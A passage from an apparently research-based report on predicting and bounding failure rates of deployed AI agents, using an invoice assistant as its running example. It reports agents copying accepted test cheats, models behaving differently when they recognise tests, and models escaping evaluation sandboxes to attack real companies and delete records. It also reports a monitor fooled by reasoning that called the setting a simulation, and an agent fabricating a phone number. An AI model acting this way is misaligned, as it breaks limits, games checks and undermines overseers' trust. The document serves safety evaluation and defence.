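The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in every row. If testers had run a large trial with lone agents and put the cheating rate below 10%, that bound would have been correct for lone agents but too low by a factor of more than nine for agents that could see an accepted cheat.

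Vaid's headline comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. In live teams, 94% of agents that could see an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But cheats are more likely to appear on problems where cheating is easy, which would widen the gap. A later experiment avoided this by planting a chosen number of accepted cheats in the record, and the effects were still very large. A single planted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The rate for GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's went from 17% to 58%.

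The sentence about acceptance involved no bad example and accurately described how the software worked. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams whose instructions left it out. An engineer could easily add such a sentence to a scaffold without thinking it needed a new safety test.

Rejecting a cheat reduces copying less than one might expect, perhaps because the rejected code still shows the next agent a method that works. A warning from an honest teammate helped a lot if it came early. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

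Agents also copied cheats written by other agents (48 of 84) far more often than cheats written by Vaid's team (11 of 84). Testers who plant their own examples of bad behaviour may therefore underestimate how readily bad behaviour spreads from one agent to another.

Suppose several copies of the invoice assistant share a log of completed payments, and the payment software rejects any payment above $6,000. One copy splits a $9,000 invoice into two payments, which the company forbids. Both are accepted and logged as accepted. Vaid's results suggest that other copies might then split invoices too.

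It is hard to say how often they would cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem that an honest agent couldn't complete, whereas most invoices can be paid properly. The cheating also didn't always last. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was marked as accepted, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

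Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently. It never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If the cases were independent, its cheating rate would be below 3.5%, with 95% confidence. However, most of Vaid's experiments used 14 problems with six agents on each. Counting problems instead of agents gives a much weaker upper bound of 19% on the share of similar problems where such a group would produce a cheat. Vaid also cites a study by other researchers in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to other settings or other versions of the model.

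### Is safety a property of the model?

These results bear on an older dispute about whether it makes sense to call a model safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, it doesn't. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email's text may be identical to an ordinary work message, because the harm is in the web page behind the link. A model asked to write the email isn't shown that page, so it could refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails.

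Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email. Their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, but they think the argument also applies, less strongly, to many accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they still see some use in training models to refuse.

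Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and he objects to blanket statements that rule out either. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what someone needs to know to judge whether a use is safe, while O'Keefe asks where it makes sense to intervene. Judging the danger may require the whole context even when training the model is the easiest way to reduce it.

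The disagreement also reflects two traditions of safety work, which John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli called *downstream* and *upstream* in 2025. Engineers who assess self-driving cars work downstream, looking at a particular system in its context of use, including the roads, speed limits and weather. Researchers who study the most advanced AI models usually work upstream, looking for dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. McDermid and colleagues think each group can learn from the other. For example, engineers have long studied common-mode failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, and the same idea could help assess the filters around a language model.

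The measurements support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a failure rate depends on the setting as well as the model. Vaid's agents went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating with the same weights, and Gringras found that the ranking of models on sycophancy changed with the scaffold. A company therefore can't look up the invoice assistant's error rate in a report on the model alone.

They don't support the stronger view that the choice of model matters little. In Vaid's test where the model could see an accepted cheat, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with Claude Opus 5.5 prevented nearly all the cheating, and none of the labels or warnings that Vaid tried on an accepted cheat prevented as much. That favours O'Keefe's position, at least for faults the model can recognise from its input. The phishing email differs because nothing in the model's input reveals the harm.

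We can't tell from this evidence how much a 0.1% error rate would change inside a real payment system. The company could avoid part of the question by sending its test requests through the finished scaffold, with the same instructions, tools and shared records that the assistant will use, but the result would apply only to that combination.

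## Can the failure rate of a deployed system be predicted before release?

Testing the finished scaffold helps only if the test requests resemble real ones. A company that writes its own test invoices will probably leave out the strange cases that cause trouble. If it already uses an earlier version of the assistant, it can do better by testing with its records of what suppliers actually sent. OpenAI uses similar records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release.

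### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they call *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
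3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind, measure how often it occurs and record the result as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The OpenAI researchers applied the method to the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools, and used another model for the grading. They left out business accounts, software that calls the model directly and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover uses like invoice processing.

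Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made without knowledge of the outcome. Even these were revised after the model's release, because the researchers had since improved their software, but they made the revisions before looking at the real rates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows five of the 20 rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. *Calculator hacking* means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched.

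| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual method, which uses difficult prompts that earlier models failed on, covers only some kinds of content. For those kinds, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual method in 7 (54%). But three of the usual method's six errors were ties, because its prompts produced no extremist content from any model. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the usual method in 7.

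Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

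Overall, the simulation's forecasts did not beat the assumption that rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). They were better for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. Still, the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, and assuming no change can never give such a warning.

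OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its pre-release forecasts. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. If a forecast failure rate of 0.1% per call for the invoice assistant were too low by the same factor, the true rate would be 2.1%, and the union bound for a 20-call invoice would rise from 2% to 42%.

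Outside testers don't have OpenAI's records, but they can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better of two models 64% of the time.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users send the new model different messages or because the test setup differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates came from the setup. They also isolated the effect of the conversations by using one setup to compare GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations with its replies in GPT-5.2's conversations.

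The test setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the test replies with different software from the product's. They have since corrected this. Tools that depend on changing information, such as web search, are a harder problem.

This is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the conversations may have mattered little only because successive GPT-5 models had similar uses. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a large change in what a model can do, and a company's first invoice assistant would be such a change. Clerks' old invoices could supply each run's first input, but not the tool results and notes that later calls would receive.

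Rates for a single model typically varied more from week to week than they changed between models. Updates to the product's instructions may explain part of this weekly variation. The researchers conclude that forecasts should probably use the most recent conversations.

### Simulating the tools

Replaying an agent's work with live tools would be dangerous because the new model could cause the kind of harm the test is meant to predict, such as deleting a file. Rebuilding every file and website as it was when the agent first did the work is often impossible.

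Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses. It also had read-only access to network services.

Realism was measured by having a judge based on GPT-5.4 compare a real continuation of each task with a simulated one and pick which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time.

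A simulator that fools a judge may still produce misbehaviour at the wrong rate, especially when both use the same model. Replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks tested this more directly, and the simulated rates were close to the real ones. But the original run helps less if the new model takes different steps, and the sample included only tasks for which OpenAI had the full state of the code.

OpenAI has since applied the method to a newer model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability.

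### What a single reply leaves out

Deployment simulation largely solves the problem of unrealistic test inputs, but it regenerates only one reply per conversation. For ordinary chat, this gives an estimate of the per-call failure rate under realistic conditions. The older model wrote all the earlier replies, so the new model's mistakes can't affect its later inputs. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several replies, but this result may not hold for an agent that works for hours without a user to correct it.

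In the Codex tests, one reply could include many tool calls, so the unit tested was closer to a whole run. But each test started from a situation the older model had helped create, whereas a new invoice assistant would build up its own notes and mistakes over hundreds of invoices.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10,000 calls a month, the invoice assistant could make an error at about that rate, once every 20 months, without the simulation revealing it.

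The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has a limit too. In 700,000 conversations, a fault that occurs once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. Williams and colleagues assume that their search finds anything that appears at least 10 times. The evidence for this assumption is thin, since it comes from a retrospective test in which the search found calculator hacking, the only significant new misbehaviour they know of from these releases.

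### Models that recognise a test

Real conversations have another advantage, because models can often recognise artificial tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. A test invoice for a round sum from "Example Ltd" could be just as easy to recognise.

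Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. But in 62% to 76% of its runs on alignment tests, GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how others would grade or monitor it, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The researchers' automated monitors more often judged that this reasoning had affected the model's decisions in these tests than in simulated deployments.

### Repeating whole tasks

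Testers who want a failure rate for runs can have an agent complete the same tasks several times. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench, with five runs per task. They measured how consistent the results were with

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

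where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and as 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. With only five runs, even pure coin-flipping would score 0.2 on average.

Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways. A broader reliability score, which also covers robustness to disturbances and how well agents predict their own success, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. Agents coped well with failing tools, but many were sensitive to harmless changes in a task's wording.

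A single successful trial does not show that a system will succeed consistently. If an assistant has a 90% chance of handling a particular invoice correctly on each attempt, it has only a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row. *Transect* (2026) points out that long agent tests are so expensive that evaluators can afford few repetitions.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured safety, combining how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm this does:

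safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

Severity is scored 0.25 for minor violations, 0.5 for medium ones and 1 for serious ones. This score is kept out of the overall average because averaging could hide catastrophic failures in an agent that is safe 99% of the time.

The severity scale can also understate large differences. The two versions of the invoice assistant each make 10 errors a month, all minor except for one lost payment by version B. If every error counts as a violation, version A's severities add up to 2.5 and version B's to 3.25. Version B looks 30% worse, although its errors cost about 100 times as much. A company should use its own cost estimates instead of the severity scale.

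The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not serious. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for an invoice assistant. The customer-service results rest on only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Even if an agent had no serious violations on any of the 26, the upper bound on the share of similar tasks where five runs would produce at least one would still be 11%.

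### Trying a task in the real world

Benchmarks like these need tasks that a program or another model can score, which excludes much of what agents do in practice. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a few long tasks in real settings, with people studying the logs closely. People may also help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test.

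In the first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, after it lost the location of some credentials. The experiment cost about $1,000. Development accounted for only $25, and nearly all the rest went to checking whether Apple had finished its review.

The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review process. A benchmark that checked only whether the app reached the store would have recorded a success. The invoice assistant might also invent a missing reference number to get a payment through. The company could look for such behaviour by letting the assistant process live invoices for a month while a person approves every payment.

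A single run provides very little evidence about how often a system fails. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation because they aim to find out what agents can do under favourable conditions and to give early warning of new abilities. They also note that such tests are hard to repeat because the websites and information available to the agent keep changing.

### Tests that reached real systems

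In 2026, several AI models entered real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving six runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

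In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
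| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Simulated at first, then real, at which point it stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abandon an impossible task, couldn't because of a fault in the test software, and broke into another organisation's system | Part of the exercise |

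In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they pursued their task recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real.

Experiments support the revised view. Researchers restarted Opus 4.7 from the point where it had found the real company, changed the evidence in some cases, and let it continue. The model took some action against the company's site in 69% of cases where the evidence was unchanged and in 67% of cases where a record showed that the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

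The incidents also show that a failure rate depends heavily on which runs testers count. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the conditions for such an attack may never have arisen in most of the other runs. Anthropic later built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

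These rates are probably higher than they would be under ordinary conditions, because an automated tester was trying to provoke harmful behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also reasoned, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

Single-turn replays would have been a poor substitute for these longer tests. Researchers had Opus 5 continue three of the original runs for one turn. It held back from the attack every time in one run, about half the time in another and almost never in the third. Anthropic warns that such results may not be reliable, because another model had produced the earlier actions.

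Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning. None had combined a task that was impossible within its limits with mixed signs of whether the environment was real. The company is now adding impossible tasks, runs with thousands of turns and tests with several agents.

Anthropic also found a weakness in its monitoring that could affect deployment simulation, where graders read the model's reasoning to detect some kinds of misbehaviour. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. One monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed it.

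### Keeping the test contained

An agent that fails a test may look for another tool, ask another agent for help or leave the test environment, whereas ordinary software doesn't usually change its strategy. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, argues that a test can therefore become a search for any route to the goal, including harmful ones. Testers often increase the danger by turning off safeguards to see what the model would do without them, as Anthropic did.

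Lu recommends a second barrier around the test environment that holds if the first one fails. Someone should check independently that each barrier works, for example by attempting an outside connection and examining the network records. Such a check could have exposed the mistake in Anthropic's tests before any model ran, and it is much easier than predicting every route an agent might try. Stopping a test has to include stopping any work that the agent has scheduled or passed to other agents, and even then it can't undo effects on outside systems.

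A model can take unauthorized actions online even when network settings are correct, because some tests need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 did this after the testers had deliberately given it access.

Before replaying old invoices, the company should try to send a one-cent payment from the test system and confirm that the bank never receives it. It should do the same with an email to a supplier. Because the test system can't reach the bank or the suppliers, the company has to simulate how they respond, and the forecast will be only as good as that simulation.

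## What can be guaranteed for a whole run?

The finance director asked about payments, so the most useful guarantee would cover each invoice as a whole. The company can get one by calibrating on complete runs. It can also calculate the risk during a run, limit what a run can do, or monitor results after release.

| Approach | Unit | Main assumption | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on complete runs | Run | Future runs resemble the test runs | A limit on the average share of runs that fail and still go through |
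| Separate limits for each kind of field | Field in a tool call | Future fields of that kind resemble the test fields | A limit on wrong values in, say, account numbers |
| Calculation during the run | Action | The stated error rates and rules are right | An upper bound on the chance that the action breaks a rule |
| Hard limits | Run or month | Software enforces the limit on every route | A maximum loss, whatever the model does |
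| Monitoring after release | Stream of runs | Someone checks the results correctly | An alarm that is rarely false, however often the company looks |

### Calibrating on complete runs

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to complete runs. While an agent works, software gives each step a risk score between 0 and 1. A step might score high because the retrieved document doesn't support the answer or because two tools disagree. The software combines the scores s₁ to s_T into one score for the run:

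run score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_T)

The run goes through if its score is at most λ. Otherwise the software intervenes, for example by passing the case to a person. To set λ, the developer collects n finished runs and has someone audit them for failures. For a given λ, a run's loss is 1 if it failed and would have gone through, and 0 otherwise. The developer then applies the earlier conformal rule with B = 1, choosing the largest λ for which (1 + sum of losses on the n runs) / (n + 1) is at most α.

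If the n runs and the next one are exchangeable as complete runs, the expected loss on the next run is at most α. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the developer already knew the next run's loss at every setting and chose the largest λ that kept the average loss over all n + 1 runs at or below α. That choice treats every run alike, so by exchangeability the next run's expected loss equals the average, which is at most α. In practice the developer doesn't know the next run's loss, so the real rule counts it as 1, the highest possible loss. The resulting λ is no larger, and lowering λ can't increase the loss. The proof uses only each run's loss, so it holds however the steps inside a run affect one another.

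A threshold for letting runs through meets the condition that more caution never increases the loss. But *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that many losses of practical interest have no adjustable setting. For example, choosing between two prompts doesn't provide one.

For a target of 0.1%, the rule needs at least 999 audited runs, with no failure among those it would have let through. One such failure raises the minimum to 1,999. These minimums limit the risk on average over possible sets of test runs. To claim 0.1% with 95% confidence, the company needs about 3,000 runs with no such failure, or 60,000 calls.

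If the original test's 3,000 calls had been used to process 150 complete invoices, with no errors, the test would have bounded the rate of faulty invoices at 2%. The union bound gave the same figure, but only by assuming that the model makes no more errors in real runs than on separate requests. Most of the extra work in testing complete runs is building a realistic test system and auditing whole invoices.

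Opoku and Banahene tested the method on an agent that retrieved passages from a public set of reading questions and sometimes called a counting tool. They used no commercial models or production traffic. In the second half of the test, they made retrieval less reliable and added more tool tasks. A threshold based only on the final answer let failures through in 35.5% of these harder runs, against a target of 8%, because an answer can look good even when it comes from the wrong document.

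The whole-run rule let failures through in 22.9% of the harder runs, also well above the target. The theorem didn't apply because the harder runs weren't exchangeable with the calibration runs. A rule based on retrieval alone did better, at 14.5%. Only a version that gave more weight to similar calibration runs met the target, at 5.5%, but it intervened in 86.4% of cases.

These percentages are shares of all the harder runs. The version that met the target let through only 13.6% of those runs, so about 40% of the runs it let through had failed. The share of all invoices is the right figure for counting wrong payments, but a low share doesn't mean that each approved payment can be trusted.

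The reweighted version has a weaker guarantee because it adds an allowance, which the developer has to estimate, for how far the runs have drifted from the calibration data. In a separate test, the median allowance for drift and sampling error was 67.5 percentage points, which would turn an 8% target into a bound of about 75%. The measured risk was only 0.3%, because the software intervened in 97.7% of runs.

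The guarantee also counts every stopped run as harmless. This is correct only if the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible and whoever takes over handles the case properly. The company would therefore have to hold each payment until the software had scored the whole run. Persistent memory can also make later runs differ from the test runs.

A poor risk score doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the software stop more good runs. A poor audit is worse, because the guarantee then limits the wrong thing. An agent's own stated confidence may not be a good enough risk score. Lin and colleagues found that, in runs of up to 50 steps, it didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Agents were also overconfident late in runs, but pooling all the steps hid this.

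### Calibrating all stages together

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) uses a similar idea for systems with a fixed number of stages. Each stage gets a score that is high when its answer is doubtful. All the scores are below a common threshold exactly when the highest one is, so the developer can calibrate a single threshold on each case's highest score. Ordinary conformal prediction then covers all the stages together, and the developer doesn't need to split an error budget among them.

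Kotte tested this on software that finds names in news text, links them to database entries and sorts them by type. The table shows how often all three stages were within their thresholds.

| Method | Target 90% | Target 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage calibrated separately | 86.5% | 65.7% |
| Error budget split equally (union bound) | 93.4% | 88.7% |
| One threshold on the highest score | 96.4% | 76.6% |

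With a target of 80%, the joint method fell short of its guarantee. Kotte's own check suggests that the calibration and test cases weren't exchangeable. With a 90% target, the first stage covered 90.2% of cases when Kotte randomly reshuffled the calibration and test data, but only 86.0% with the actual split. Kotte attributes the shortfall to loose thresholds, but a conformal threshold can't fall short on average if the cases are exchangeable.

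A more basic problem is that the experiment's scores measured each model's confidence in its own top answer, whether or not that answer was right. The 96.4% is therefore the share of cases in which all three models were confident enough, and it doesn't show how often they were correct. The theorem is sound, but a company that wanted to guarantee correct payments would have to calibrate on scores that use the audited answers.

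Joint calibration also requires every stage's score on the same set of cases. Li points out that stages from different vendors may report only a pass or a fail, in which case the company has to fall back on the union bound or audit complete runs.

### Account numbers and other high-risk fields

A low average error rate can hide a high rate where errors do the most harm. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) divides the fields of a tool call into roles. A *target* field, such as an account number or an email recipient, determines where an action goes. A *content* field, such as the body of an email, may legitimately reflect what an outsider wrote. The paper counts a violation when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the software lets the value through.

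Suppose the company limits violations to 1% of all fields, and 12% of fields are targets, as in their data. If every violation falls on a target, the rate among targets can reach 1% / 0.12, or about 8%. In one benchmark with an average limit of 10%, for example, only 2.9% of all fields had violations, but every attacked target field got through.

The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each role, using the same formula but counting only that role's fields in n. A limit of 0.1% on account numbers therefore needs at least 999 account numbers in the calibration set, or about 3,000 for 95% confidence. Rare roles have too few examples for such a low limit. Credentials, such as passwords, appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, so their lowest possible limit was about 4%. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with other high-risk fields, but the guarantee then covers only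 the pool's average, which can again hide a high rate for credentials.

On recorded runs from six models, role limits reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.7% to zero. They also reduced the share of completed tasks from 35.1% to 9.9% when the software rejected suspicious calls, or to 25.2% when it restored trusted values. The recorded agents couldn't react to these interventions, so live results could differ. When attackers avoided leaving the exact value in readable text, the recalibrated limits still held, but with the weakest detector the software blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

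In the invoice assistant, each payment has one account field, so a limit on that role would directly limit the share of payments that outsiders redirect. It wouldn't cover a digit that the model misreads on its own. The method also doesn't cover choosing the wrong tool, leaving out an action or taking actions in the wrong order.

### Rare and very large losses

An average also treats a thousand losses of $20 like one loss of $20,000. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, instead limit a weighted average of the worst outcomes:

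tail risk = ∫ w(u) Q(u) du, from u = c to 1

Here Q(u) is the loss that a share u of outcomes don't exceed, and c is the point where the tail begins. The weights w(u) rise with u and add up to 1. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 loses $20,000 and the rest lose nothing. The average loss is $20 per invoice, but over the worst 5% of invoices it is $400 with equal weights and more with rising weights.

Before each step, the software generates several possible outputs for the proposed action. It uses fixed rules and a language model to estimate the loss from each one, then compares the resulting tail risk with what remains of the run's risk budget. If the step would exceed the budget, the agent tries another action. After a few failed attempts, the run ends with a safe default response.

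The weak point is the sampling. With 20 samples, an outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance would be missing 98% of the time, and weighting can't account for an outcome that was never sampled. The budget limits estimated costs, which may not match real losses, and unlike conformal calibration, it doesn't limit the rate of harmful runs.

On one benchmark, the method reduced the average attack success rate across four models from 76.9% to 45.2% for direct attacks and from 48.6% to 29.7% for attacks hidden in material the agent reads. With GPT-5.2, replacing the tail measure with an ordinary average raised the success rate of direct attacks from 48.4% to 77.8%. The rate without any defence was only 69.8%, so the missing tail measure may not fully explain the increase. The results support using the method as an extra filter, but the company would still need another way to limit its largest losses.

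### Calculating the risk during a run

Calibration takes place before a run begins. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates a risk bound for each action during the run and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, adds the contents of file B and emails the result to an outside company. A classifier gives a 90% chance that A is sensitive and a 20% chance that B is. The redaction tool, which removes the sensitive data, fails 10% of the time. The software builds a *derivation graph*, which links each fact to the facts it follows from:

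| Fact | Follows from | Highest possible probability | Probability if the inputs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted copy of A is sensitive | A is sensitive **and** redaction fails | 10% | 9% |
| Emailed file is sensitive | Redacted copy is sensitive **or** B is sensitive | 30% | 27.2% |

Two events can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, so the first bound is the smaller of 90% and 10%. The second is a union bound, 10% + 20% = 30%. A company that blocked emails with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one, but would let it through if it assumed independence. As with checkers that miss the same errors, the difference can be much larger. For example, running the redaction tool twice doesn't help if it always misses the same kind of data.

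A per-call guarantee is directly useful here because an engineer can get a tool's failure rate from the same kind of test that gave the invoice assistant's model its 0.1% bound. The other inputs come from calibrated classifiers. The final bound holds however the errors depend on each other, but it assumes that the rates apply to the files in this run and that attackers can't change them. Solko-Breslin and colleagues take the second assumption as given, but an attacker who knows which formats the redaction tool misses could easily change its failure rate.

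The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so the researchers use a faster method that never underestimates the risk but may overestimate it. This method took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on recorded agent tasks. On one set of tasks, it caught every action with a worst-case risk above 20%, while a simulation that assumed independence missed 40% of them.

These results test the calculation but don't measure its effect on real leaks. The researchers chose the input probabilities at random and counted an action as a violation if its exact worst-case risk was above the threshold. They left out the larger graphs, for which they couldn't calculate the exact answer. In long runs that combine many files, the bound can rise to 100%, as the union bound does. Someone must also specify what each tool does to sensitive data, which is hard when an agent writes its own programs.

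The threshold applies to each action separately. If the assistant sent 500 emails a month, each with a risk just under 1%, the company could expect about five leaks a month on average. A monthly guarantee would need to limit the total risk across all the emails.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

The company can bound some losses without knowing any error rate. Suppose its payment software refuses automatic payments above a fixed amount. For an assistant that handles 500 invoices a month, the table shows the most the company could lose through wrong payments, however badly the model behaves.

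| Limit | Most a run can lose | Most a month can lose |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 per payment | No fixed limit, since a run can make many payments | No fixed limit |
| $6,000 per run | $6,000 | $3 million |
| $6,000 per run, and $20,000 a month in total to accounts outside the supplier register | $6,000 | $20,000 to unknown accounts |

Splitting a $9,000 invoice into two payments gets around a limit on each payment, but not a limit on their total. *Agentic Security* (2026) similarly argues that, for agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, limits on a single call, a whole session and the number of turns restrict different things, and none implies the others. It recommends enforcing all three outside the model.

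A money limit combined with an error rate also bounds the expected loss, as in the earlier calculation with capped payments. If the error rate turns out to be 20 times as high as assumed, that bound fails, but the $20,000 limit on payments to unknown accounts still holds.

Limits on the number of steps are weaker, because they restrict activity and affect harm only indirectly. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the most steps that keep the chance of losing control below a tolerance τ:

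K = ln(1 − τh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

Here e is the chance per step of losing control, and h is the chance per step that the run ends for any reason. If the tolerance τ is at least e/h, no step limit is necessary. With e = 0.01%, h = 5% and τ = 0.1%, the limit is 13 steps. If e is 0.02% instead, the limit is five. The paper therefore describes the result as conditional on its model and not as a guarantee.

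*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends budgets for tool calls, text, time and the risk of a harmful change. An agent that reaches one of these budgets has to stop, ask for help or undo its work. Software can count the first three, but the risk has to be estimated. Similarly, for the limit on unauthorized actions in LoopHarness, violations of written rules can be counted, but a detection rate is needed for all other unauthorized actions.

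The company can require a person's approval for irreversible actions above a limit. This safeguard is only as reliable as the person's check, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause approval fatigue. Approvals are therefore best kept for the cases that matter most, such as a first payment to a new account.

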